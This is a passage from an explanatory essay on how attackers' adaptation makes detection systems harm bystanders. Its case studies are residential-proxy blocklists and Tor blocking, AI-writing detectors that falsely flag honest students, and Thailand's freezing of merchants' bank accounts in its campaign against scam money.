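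Meanwhile, the household keeps using its connection. Over 24 hours, four out of five requests that Cloudflare received from active proxy addresses came directly from the homes and were benign. Blocking those addresses would therefore turn away four benign requests for every proxied one. This is the best measurement of how blocking, the simplest response to this adaptation, would affect bystanders, although Cloudflare published it to explain why it had chosen a different response.

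The harm would spread further where subscribers share addresses. Suppose one household in 1,000 has a device that sends abusive traffic, these households are scattered at random, and a blocklist includes all of their addresses. If *n* households use each address, the fraction of households behind a listed address is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table shows this fraction and how it changes when the number of households with such a device doubles.

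| Households per address | Behind a listed address, 1 in 1,000 compromised | Behind a listed address, 2 in 1,000 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 18% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |

Doubling the number of compromised homes therefore adds 0.1 percentage points where every household has its own address, but about 15 points where 200 households share one.

Real blocklists catch far fewer addresses than this. The security company GreyNoise (2026) recorded four billion malicious sessions over 90 days and found that 39% of the addresses behind them were home connections. It saw 78% of those home addresses only once or twice before they disappeared, too briefly for a blocklist to catch them. Most of these households presumably never notice anything, and the harm falls on whoever the attackers reach. GreyNoise's figures also include worms and botnets (networks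 of hijacked devices), so not all the traffic came from people who had rented a proxy to avoid detection.

### The size of the networks and the risk to owners

According to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), proxy companies recruit devices by paying app developers to include their code, hiding the terms in free VPN services, or offering people money for spare bandwidth. Criminals also install the software on television boxes and digital picture frames before anyone buys them. Some owners have agreed to share their connection, often without realising that criminals would use it.

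The FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024) describes a service that began in 2014 and came to include over 19 million compromised addresses in more than 190 countries. Muncaster's *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (2026) reports an estimate by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, that proxy services use 20 million American connections. Such totals are hard to compare because some count devices and others count addresses, and one device can have many addresses over the years.

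Google and its partners acted against three large networks in 2026. In January they disrupted IPIDEA, which more than 550 groups of attackers had used in a single week, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026). In July they acted against NetNut, the network of smart TVs and streaming boxes, and the FBI seized hundreds of its domains. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes the third action, on 2 November, against a network of TV boxes that a Chinese manufacturer had shipped with malicious software already installed. Google expected this takedown to cut off at least another 10 million compromised devices.

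Takedowns of proxy networks help bystanders without making any website stricter, but the effect may not last. The Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen proxy companies buy capacity from competitors after losing their own devices. GreyNoise reports that IPIDEA lost 40% of its devices and that its operators replaced them with data-centre servers within weeks. Attackers who use those servers should at least be easier to block without blocking homes.

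Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, warns that an internet provider may cut off the owner of a hijacked device until they fix the problem, and that the FBI may visit them. The FBI says in its notice that the traffic can make the owner appear responsible for a crime. Neither Whittaker nor the FBI says how many people this has happened to. The FBI also advises businesses to block addresses associated with residential proxy networks. If a shop blocked incoming traffic from these addresses, and Cloudflare's four-in-five figure applied, most of the requests it refused would be legitimate.

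### From one address to a whole country

Small websites have recorded more clearly how operators respond. Since the boom in generative AI, many have struggled with *scrapers*, programs that copy whole sites, often to train AI models. In *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge*, Corbet (2025), who edits the Linux developer news site LWN, explains that the site had limited requests per address for years, but scrapers began spreading their requests over many addresses to stay under the limit. Some of these addresses were neighbours, so LWN began limiting each block of 256 addresses, which slowed those scrapers down.

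Others then came from millions of addresses around the world, each making no more than two or three requests a week. To catch these with a rate limit, LWN would have had to limit its readers to a couple of pages a week. Instead, it relied on its existing limits and made its servers faster, so the operator bore much of the burden.

Not every operator could do that. Administrators of Pagure, the Fedora Linux project's code-hosting site, blocked all traffic from Brazil after repeated attempts to deal with bots had failed, according to Slashdot's *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic*. Jonglez (2025), in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, reported that another project received requests in April 2025 from huge numbers of home addresses, mostly Brazilian, that were extremely difficult to limit or block.

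Fedora's block is the clearest evidence here that adaptation made an operator flag more bystanders. The administrators tried narrower measures first, and when those failed they blocked all of Brazil, which made every honest visitor from there a false positive. Pagure serves a specialist audience, so few people may have noticed.

LWN's adjustments to its site during a later attack also seem to have blocked some real readers. The attack came from over 800,000 addresses in a few hours. Corbet said the adjustments were holding it off, and asked real users who were being turned away to tell him which browser they used. A handful of readers replied, naming ordinary versions of Firefox and Safari, but there were too few replies to estimate an error rate.

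### Shared reputation on Tor

Tor users faced this problem years earlier. The Tor network hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. A website sees only the last of these, the *exit relay*, so everyone who uses that relay shares its reputation. *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking* (Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2017) found that 88% of exit relays were on at least one commercial blocklist, compared with 0.3% of addresses at a large American university.

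That figure leaves out the 6 lists, of the 84 containing Tor addresses, that block Tor as a matter of policy. When the researchers set up ten exit relays, one of these lists included all ten within three hours. Another contained 35% of the relays that only pass traffic along inside Tor. These relays never connect to websites, so blocking them does not stop any abuse.

The researchers also loaded the front pages of the 500 most popular websites through Tor. In about 20% of attempts, the site blocked them or required an extra step, such as a CAPTCHA. An earlier study found that 3.6% of the top 1,000 sites blocked Tor in 2015, but its simpler method missed many cases, so blocking had not necessarily increased.

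Some volunteers who run Tor relays tried to avoid blocklists by restricting the kinds of traffic they carried. This made Tor somewhat less useful to them and their users, but it didn't make the relays less likely to be blocklisted. The probable reason is that they still had to allow web browsing, where most of the abuse occurs.

Tor users know that they share an address, and most can switch to an ordinary browser if they are willing to give up their anonymity. Customers behind CGNAT can't escape a shared address by switching browsers, and a VPN might not help either, since Singh and colleagues found 69% of one popular VPN's free addresses on blocklists.

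### Judging requests instead of addresses

The simplest remedy is to identify shared addresses and restrict them less. Ramanathan and colleagues published their list of reused addresses and suggested that spam filters use it for *greylisting*, in which a mail server initially refuses a message but accepts it if the sender tries again. They thought operators should block even shared addresses during floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline. Cloudflare is using its classifier to adjust its own defences and is working with customers on theirs. But looser restrictions also benefit any attacker behind a shared address, and attackers who learn of them have a reason to seek out such addresses.

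A more ambitious remedy is to score each request separately, so that a website can refuse proxied traffic from a home and still serve the people who live there. AminAzad and colleagues first tried measuring delay, because a proxied request travels further. That worked in the laboratory, but on the internet it flagged people in regions that depend on satellite connections, whose requests are slow anyway. They then combined delay with signs of how proxy addresses behave. In one attack that Cloudflare had previously missed, the new model correctly classified 95% of requests, but Cloudflare gave no false-positive rate for the model.

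A small site can't easily build a model like Cloudflare's, which depends on patterns across an enormous amount of traffic. The site could pay a large company to filter its visitors, but Corbet is reluctant to expose LWN's readers to another intermediary.

The clues a small site can check itself are cruder. In the comments under Corbet's article, a reader who works on such defences suggested treating visitors as suspicious until they load the site's small icon, which browsers fetch automatically and scrapers usually ignore. Another reader replied that he had turned these icons off to save time on a slow connection. The first reader advised slowing suspicious visitors rather than blocking them, because such methods still produce many false positives.

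Other sites make every visitor's browser do some computation. GNOME, another free-software project, adopted Anubis, which requires each browser to solve a small puzzle before it can see a page. One puzzle takes little computing power, but millions could be expensive for a scraper. Honest visitors have a short wait, which is longer on an old phone. They also have to let the site run JavaScript code, which some people disable for privacy or security. LWN has avoided requiring JavaScript for that reason, even though it could exempt logged-in readers.

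Cryptographic identification could let websites rely much less on addresses. In Privacy Pass, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a visitor first passes a check, such as solving a CAPTCHA or proving that they have a genuine phone. The issuer then signs tokens that the visitor's browser can use on other websites, and it can't link a used token to the person who received it. Honest people behind a shared address could get through regardless of what its other users did. But if the check requires a recent phone from an approved manufacturer, people with older or unusual devices will fail it. Attackers can also still collect tokens by buying real phones or paying people to solve CAPTCHAs.

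## AI-writing detectors and honest students

A teacher who doubts an essay has no check comparable to the puzzle a website can give a suspicious visitor, because the essay was written days earlier and out of sight. Many schools and universities therefore use *AI-writing detectors*, which estimate from the text alone whether a language model produced it. The operator is the teacher or university, although a company supplies the detector. The adversaries are students who hand in AI-generated work against the rules, and the bystanders are students who wrote their own.

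Turnitin, which had long sold plagiarism checkers to schools, added AI detection in 2023. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) cites a national survey in which more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used a detector in the previous school year. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building such checkers, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that an AI detector has no source to show. It gives the teacher a number that neither the teacher nor the student can check.

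The base rate is much higher for AI-written essays than for the rare offenders sought in airport-style screening. Suppose students used AI to write 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 180 AI-written essays and eight honest ones, so only about 4% of its flags are wrong. A teacher who trusts the detector will usually be right, which makes it harder for the eight honest students to be believed, because their denials sound just like those of the other 180.

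### What the detectors measure

Many detectors rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is always 1/5, the perplexity is 5, and if it is always 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of a person with a small vocabulary who sticks to common phrases.

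Perplexity also depends on the subject. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) describe how a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist produced AI text surprising enough to get past two detectors. The Binoculars detector corrects for this by dividing the log-perplexity by a second number, which measures how surprising one language model's predictions are to another. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text.

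It isn't always clear what should count as an error. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), text that AI has lightly edited can be treated as AI writing or as human writing with some help, and the resulting rates aren't comparable as ordinary errors. NPR spoke to Zi Shi, an Ohio student whose first language is Mandarin. He wrote an essay himself and tidied it with Grammarly, an AI grammar checker, and the detector GPTZero flagged it. Whether the flag was a false positive depends on what his school allows.

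### Rewriting tools and Turnitin's response

Companies soon began to sell *humanizers*, programs that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human-written. By June 2026, promotional videos for them were widespread on TikTok and YouTube, according to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Rewriting tends to make AI text less predictable, and so more like human writing. Thorat and Caines describe a detector that rated an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human one 95% of the time when the AI text came from unfamiliar models, but only 75% of the time when somebody had paraphrased it.

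Turnitin (2025) announced on 27 August that its detector could now catch text that students had put through humanizers. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) explained that these tools hide some signs of AI but leave traces of their own, and that Turnitin had updated its model to recognise the leading ones. Like Gmail when it responded to disguised spam, Turnitin changed its detector instead of simply making it stricter. The company also told NPR that it cares more about avoiding false accusations than about catching all AI writing.

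Some honest students put their own essays through a humanizer as a precaution, and the update could hurt them because those essays may contain the same traces as rewritten AI text. If only rewritten AI text contains those traces, the update doesn't hurt honest students.

### Error rates from almost zero to 91%

The best-known figure about honest writers comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as AI-written. The same detectors made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The likely reason is that the detectors treated low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common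 words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

Individual cases fit this pattern. Ken Sahib, a multilingual student in New York who had grown up mostly in Italy, received a zero for summarising a reading, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* But the 61% figure is for detectors from early 2023, and Goldbach still cited it in November 2026 as evidence of how detectors fail. NPR describes the research on bias against non-native speakers as limited and contradictory.

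Newer commercial detectors can wrongly flag far less human writing than older ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. With the threshold at 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of these passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older free detector, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 95%.

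Zero errors in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would flag 150 of them. None of the passages were student essays. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews of under 50 words.

Jabarian and Imas propose that an operator first set a *policy cap*, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. The operator then adjusts each detector's threshold on text known to be human until it meets the cap, and chooses the detector that misses the least AI text. The table gives the results as ranges across the four language models. The last column comes from a separate test without a cap, in which the researchers ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. The ranges in that column also cover the different kinds of text.

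| Detector | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% | AI text missed, cap of 1% | Rewritten AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–3% | 26–77% |

GPTZero's figure is 100% because the 0.7% of human passages it flagged all scored above 0.9. It could therefore meet the stricter cap only with a threshold so high that it flagged nothing.

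A policy cap on false positives has the opposite effect to the fixed detection rate in the earlier example with two bell curves. As adversaries get better at disguise, more of them get through, but bystanders are flagged no more often. This works only if the text used to set the threshold resembles the text the detector is later used on.

AI-text detectors often flag a larger share of human writing outside their own test data. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested several academic detectors on comments from Reddit and from the YouTube channels of three American news networks. The comments dated from 2019, when hardly anyone could have generated them with AI, so the researchers treated every flag as a false positive. They had set the threshold of one detector, RAIDAR, to flag 1% of human text in its own test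 data, but it flagged between 9% and 21% of the comments. Another detector, RADAR, flagged between 40% and 73%.

Dutta and colleagues also compared communities. RADAR flagged 73% of comments from a forum about Black Twitter and 40% from a forum for Republicans, and Binoculars also flagged the first forum more often. However, RAIDAR and a fourth detector, Ghostbuster, flagged the Black Twitter forum least of the three Reddit forums tested. On YouTube, RAIDAR, RADAR and Ghostbuster all flagged comments about LGBTQ+ people more often than the networks' comments in general. The detectors seem to make different mistakes, so an honest writer who passes one may still be flagged by another.

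Thorat and Caines's study comes closest to classroom use. They trained classifiers on the same collection of texts with two methods, and both kinds did well on test data from that collection. They then tested the classifiers on student essays from elsewhere. The best classifier from the standard method flagged 91% of the honest essays, and the best from the other method flagged 0.7%. Both caught about 85% of the AI-written essays.

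| Study | Human text | Detector | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (2023) | English-test essays by non-native speakers | Average of seven | 61% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews | Three commercial detectors | 0–0.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas | The same passages | Free detector trained on GPT-2 | 95% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Social media comments | RADAR | 40–73% |
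| Dutta and colleagues | The same kinds of comments | Other academic detectors | 9–30% |
| Thorat and Caines | Student essays from outside the training data | Two training methods | 0.7% and 91% |

These results are compatible. Jabarian and Imas tested newer, commercial detectors on mostly edited prose, while Dutta and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and used informal comments, some only a little over 50 tokens long. The choice of detector matters most, since different detectors had error rates of 0% and 95% on the same passages. But a low error rate on one kind of text is weak evidence of a low rate on another, and none of these studies measured Turnitin's error rate on ordinary coursework. Turnitin puts its false-positive rate below 1%, a figure that Plagiarism Today said needed independent testing.

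### Did catching rewritten text harm honest writers?

One could measure the effect on honest students by scoring the same honest essays just before and just after a developer updates its detector to catch rewritten text. Universities have plenty of essays from before ChatGPT to use. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that they would have to resubmit work from before 27 August 2025 if they wanted the new check. Resubmitting would have given them two scores for the same essay. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, for Turnitin or any other detector.

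The StealthGPT test can't fill this gap. Jabarian and Imas put only AI passages through the tool and kept the human passages and the detectors the same, so the test measured how often adversaries escaped detection.

RADAR's results suggest that making a detector more robust can harm bystanders. Its developers trained it against a second model that kept rewriting AI text to evade it, and it learned to detect the rewritten text. It also had by far the highest false-positive rates in the audit. Training on many kinds of disguised AI text might lead a detector to flag almost any text. But RADAR also differs from the other detectors in other ways, and the audit didn't include a version without this training, so the training may not be the cause.

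Pangram is strong evidence that a detector can catch humanized text without harming honest writers. It missed at most 5% of rewritten text in any category while flagging almost no human passages. According to Thorat and Caines, Pangram's developers look for texts that the detector misclassifies and retrain it on them. Dutta and colleagues tried something similar with RAIDAR, adding human comments it had wrongly flagged to its examples of human writing. Its false-positive rate fell from 15% to 9% on Fox News comments, but only from 17% to 15% on MSNBC comments.

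Developers of these detectors have a huge supply of text from before about 2020 that is almost certainly human, so they can find and correct cases where a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI. Lenders have no similar check, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. The older text will become less useful as people's writing changes, especially if they pick up habits from the AI text they read.

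### How honest students protect themselves

Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, told NPR that teachers had accused her of using AI on three assignments in one school year. One teacher sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability of AI use in a piece about the music she listens to, and lowered her grade. Edward Tian, a co-founder of GPTZero, says a score below 50% on his detector means the text is more likely human. The teacher had in effect chosen a much lower threshold, and used a detector that the district didn't pay for and advised staff not to rely on. After meeting Ostovitz's mother, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

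The student now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they mark as suspicious, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. This extra work is a clear example of social burden, because she does it to get the verdict she already deserves.

Precautions can take a lot of time compared with the risk. If a detector flags 1% of honest assignments, a student who spends half an hour per assignment on precautions spends 50 hours for every false flag she avoids, even if the precautions always work. Students may still think this worthwhile. At that error rate, someone who hands in 40 essays over a degree has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag if the errors are random. The errors probably aren't random, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once will tend to flag it again.

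Other students give up quality instead of time. NBC News's *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes students who deliberately simplify their writing, record themselves as they work or put their essays through humanizers. SFCC's *Faculty Help*, a college library guide, summarises a May 2025 New York Times report that also found honest students taking extreme measures to avoid accusations. Maye (2026), in *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI*, describes an honest student who took up generative AI only to avoid being flagged, after hearing a rumour that em dashes trigger detectors.

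Nobody has counted how many students do these things, and journalists seek out the worst cases. Adversaries' adaptation also doesn't account for all of this burden. Detectors made mistakes before anyone tried to fool them, so students would have reason to keep their drafts even if humanizers didn't exist.

Adaptation makes it harder for students to clear their names. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, runs every essay through GPTZero, and when the score is above 50% he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent and how much they changed. This is a sensible way to protect honest students, but the videos that advertise humanizers also advertise *autotypers*, which imitate a person typing so that the revision history looks genuine. As more students use them, an honest student's revision history will prove less, and the case for recording hours of video will grow stronger.

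Detector updates can also make checking a draft beforehand less reliable. When Turnitin changed its detector again in autumn 2025, University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned that scores might differ between drafts submitted before the change and final versions submitted after it. A student whose draft passed before the update could be flagged for handing in much the same essay afterward. The university described the update as part of Turnitin's response to changes in generative AI, so the contest between detectors and AI tools affects honest students here, though Bristol gave no figures on how often scores rose.

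The problem is spreading beyond schools as editors use detectors to screen submissions. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that writers who say they were falsely accused are left unsure what triggered the result.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a history course. Newby is autistic and had worked on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor marked it zero and reported him, adding that it didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The professor said Newby had admitted using Grammarly, which Newby disputed.

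Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal.

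On 28 January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026). The professor's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the other two detectors' results, and let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

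The ruling is a precedent about fair procedure. It contains no finding on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or who wrote the essay, so colleges could comply with it while using the same detector at the same threshold. It also isn't evidence that adaptation harmed a bystander. Turnitin flagged the essay nine months before it announced its update against humanizers, so that update can't have caused the flag.

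The case does show how expensive overturning a flag can be. Newby's mother told Newsday the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. Few families could spend that much over a workshop, so most students in his position would presumably accept the finding. Their cases would then look like correct verdicts in the university's records.

### Universities that switch the detector off

Some institutions have stopped using AI detectors because of their errors. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that such detectors are unreliable and biased against students whose first language isn't English. Newsday's report on the Newby ruling says a growing number of colleges have banned detectors. Adelphi defended Turnitin in court as reliable and accurate, and after losing said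 only that it was evaluating the decision.

Without a detector, no honest student is falsely flagged, but some students still cheat. In November 2026 England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach reports its conclusion that many unsupervised assessments "can be completed to a high standard using AI tools" with little engagement from students. This cheating also harms honest students if employers stop trusting the degree or if they are graded against classmates who cheated.

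The main alternative is to watch students work. Some professors now have them write in class with pencil and paper, and others hold oral exams, sometimes with an AI system asking the questions. An honest student then has little to prove, because the teacher has seen the work. The extra work falls on staff, who have to redesign courses and spend longer on marking. Britt Paris, who chairs the AI committee of the American Association of University Professors, told Newsday that many of the part-time lecturers doing this work earn about $2,000 per class.

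## Bank accounts frozen in Thailand's campaign against scam money

Banks decide within seconds whether to stop a suspicious payment, but often don't learn until much later whether they were right. By then a scammer may have moved the money through several accounts, and the police will want to freeze whatever is left in them. In September 2025, Thai banks and police froze so many accounts this way that shopkeepers began refusing bank transfers. The police said scammers had started laundering money through honest shops. If so, the scammers' adaptation was a direct cause of the harm to shopkeepers, but not the only one.

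### How banks look for stolen money

A bank's fraud detector typically gives each payment a *risk score* based on details such as the amount, the device, the recipient and the customer's habits. The bank may ask the customer to confirm a payment that scores above one threshold, and may hold or decline a payment that scores above a higher one. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG (2025), 51% of banks said they blocked payments that might be linked to scams.

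Banks train these detectors on past payments labelled as fraudulent or honest, and many of the labels come from customers' complaints. The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams After Public Losses* (2025) reports that Sethaput Suthiwartnarueput, then governor of the Bank of Thailand, said in a speech that victims took more than 18 hours on average to notice a scam, while the money was gone in three minutes. A payment that the bank declines may never get a reliable label.

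Scam transfers are also a very small share of all transfers. PromptPay, Thailand's instant-transfer system, handles more than 76 million transactions a day, while officials were receiving just over 1,000 new fraud reports a day in September 2025. A detector that stopped one in every 1,000 legitimate transfers would interrupt about 76,000 a day.

Scammers receive and move stolen money through *mule accounts*, which are bank accounts in other people's names. Some owners knowingly rent out their accounts and others are unaware of the misuse, according to a government press release published by Judd (2025) in *Thai Police Adjusting Measures to Fight Scam Mule Accounts*. The transfers can look the same to a bank whether the owner is a willing adversary or an unwitting bystander.

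Banks therefore assess recipients as well as payments. One warning sign, according to The Nation, is many small transactions in a short period followed by one large transfer. A food stall that takes a hundred small payments and then pays its supplier would fit that pattern too.

### Scoring customers and tracing transfers

Thailand's system combines scoring with simpler rules. Vixio's *Thailand Launches Multi-Agency Crackdown On Mule Accounts* (2025) describes the colour codes the central bank introduced in July 2024. "Black" mules are people listed as offenders, "grey" mules are people reported to the police or a bank, and "brown" mules are customers whose behaviour a bank finds unusual. In March 2025 the central bank added a "dark brown" category for accounts that involved no breach of the law but looked suspicious enough for a bank to report. Their owners could no longer open new accounts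 or receive transfers.

The Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association (2024) said that banks would now act against people rather than single accounts. This stops a mule from switching to another account, but one mistake can now affect all of a person's accounts.

The other detector traces stolen money. Banks share transfer records through the Central Fraud Registry, so when a victim complains, the banks and the authorities can follow the money from bank to bank and suspend the accounts it reached. An account is suspect if it received money from a mule account, a rule that needs no trained model.

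Most of the September freezes seem to have come from this rule. The central bank said the freezes affected only accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025). But the head of the cyber police said banks also automatically froze accounts that suddenly received large sums from unusual sources, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). Neither said how many freezes came from each method.

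The number of steps a tracing rule follows works much like a classifier's threshold, even though the rule has no score. Suppose each account passes stolen money to three others. Following the money for two steps reaches 12 accounts, and four steps reaches 120. The later accounts are also more likely to belong to innocent people, because criminals eventually spend the money.

### From the April decree to the September freezes

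Thailand's emergency decree on technology crime took effect on 13 April 2025, according to the securities regulator, SEC Thailand. The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025) identifies the decree as the legal basis for suspending money on a suspicious trail. The decree also makes banks, telecom companies and social media platforms jointly liable for scam losses unless they prove they met regulatory standards, Fintech News Singapore reports. That gives banks a reason to freeze money more readily even if scammers haven't changed their methods.

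Trairong Phiewphan, who heads the police's Cyber Crime Investigation Bureau, says in The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* (2025) that scammers did change their methods. Gangs used to move money through several mule accounts and then convert it into cryptocurrency. As monitoring intensified, they began using the mule accounts to buy goods, which they resold for cash. They bought from large retailers at first and later from small vendors as well. One reason may be that Thai cryptocurrency firms must turn away new customers listed as black or grey mules and restrict existing ones, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Thailand* explains.

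Scammers can hide stolen money in a shop's sales because shopkeepers take payments from strangers all day and can't tell which ones are stolen. The police couldn't simply exempt shops, because some vendors had staged fake sales for a commission, according to Trairong.

Meanwhile, the authorities were tracing the money further than before. Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the central bank, explained why in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). Victims took about 20 hours to report a scam, which gave criminals time to buy things and create more transactions, so the authorities had to "cast a wide net" to recover money for the victims.

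Both changes were probably necessary for so many shops to be affected. If the gangs had kept buying cryptocurrency, tracing the money further would mostly have led to more mules, and the shops would have kept their takings if the authorities had frozen only the mule accounts. But the evidence that scammers adapted comes from the police, who were under pressure to explain the freezes and gave no figures for how much money went through shops.

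The public outcry came in mid-September, after suspensions had already fallen. According to The Pattaya News (2025), they peaked at around 14,000 in the week of 17–23 August and were down to about 10,000 a week by early September. By the time of the outcry, more of the people affected may have been honest merchants, or complaints may have spread on social media. The weekly totals don't separate merchants from other account holders, so they don't show which explanation is right. A technical fault on 1 September had also added to the alarm by making some banks show outdated balances.

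### A merchant's 169,000 baht

Thai Newsroom relayed several cases that the newspaper Naewna had taken from a Facebook page, so the details are third-hand. In one, a merchant received about 169,000 baht (roughly $5,200) from a customer she didn't know. The banking system marked the payment as a transfer from a mule account and froze it for seven days. Her bank told her only that the police had reported it, and she didn't know whom to contact.

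If she had already handed over the goods, she had neither the goods nor the money for seven days. That delay hurts a small business that needs to buy more stock, but if the authorities had returned the money to a scam victim, the seller would have lost it permanently. At a profit margin of 10%, a figure invented for illustration, she would have had to sell another 1.7 million baht of goods to make up the loss.

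Another person's account was frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht, or about $26. The bank branch lifted the first freeze, but a cybercrime police unit sent a second order to the head office. In a third case, a merchant needed almost two months, 20 kilograms of documents and tens of thousands of baht to get her account back.

Freezing all of a person's bank accounts can harm someone who never touched the stolen money. In The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025), a hospital doctor reported that banks had frozen nine of his accounts, including those that received his salary. He said a fraud gang had used his ID number to open an electronic wallet, which then received stolen money.

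### Shops that stopped taking transfers

Fear of a freeze affected many more people than the freezes did. Customers queued at cash machines, and some shops put up signs refusing transfers and QR-code payments. An electronics shop owner in Uthai Thani said she couldn't tell which customers were genuine. Taking only cash was nearly impossible for a durian and seafood vendor in Khon Kaen, who received 70–80% of her daily sales by transfer.

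This is a form of social burden that the theory doesn't usually describe. An honest trader can't make a stranger's payment look more legitimate, so the only sure way to avoid a flag is to refuse the payment, which may lose the sale.

Some businesses kept accepting digital payments. Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025) found vendors at Siriwattana Market still taking QR payments because they couldn't sell their goods otherwise. *Frozen bank account fears hamper QR codes* (Mornkum and Wiriyapong, 2025) reports that the president of the Restaurant Association said none of its members had had an account frozen or had stopped accepting transfers, though he expected rural restaurants to be worried.

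The panic was also short. Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusual cash withdrawals in September, and said that people were paying normally again by October.

### Holding only the disputed money

The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) describes new procedures that the central bank and the Thai Bankers' Association announced on 15 September. Banks would release an innocent customer's money within four hours of a complaint, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. They would also tell customers about a suspension the same night and explain how to challenge it. The central bank promised a system that would release innocent customers' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

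The digital ministry's permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, said banks should hold only the suspicious sum, for up to seven days, and leave the rest of the account usable. He presented this as the existing rule and said freezing a whole account required a formal seizure order. Thai Newsroom's cases suggest that banks did not always do this and that some people lost access to everything.

Even a hold on one sum can block a whole account if the owner has already spent the money. Suppose a shop received 20,000 baht from a mule account and had only 5,000 baht left when a hold was placed on the full 20,000. The shop's balance would then be minus 15,000. Daranee acknowledged that some customers had seen negative balances for this reason.

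The new procedure of holding only the disputed sum would have spared the person with the 860-baht transfer almost all of the trouble. It would not have helped the merchant, whose bank had frozen only the 169,000 baht. She needed the faster release. Most of the new measures make false positives less harmful but not rarer. The exception was a promise to suspend only accounts directly connected to a fraud case, which in effect means following the money through fewer accounts.

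### Three million accounts and a few dozen releases

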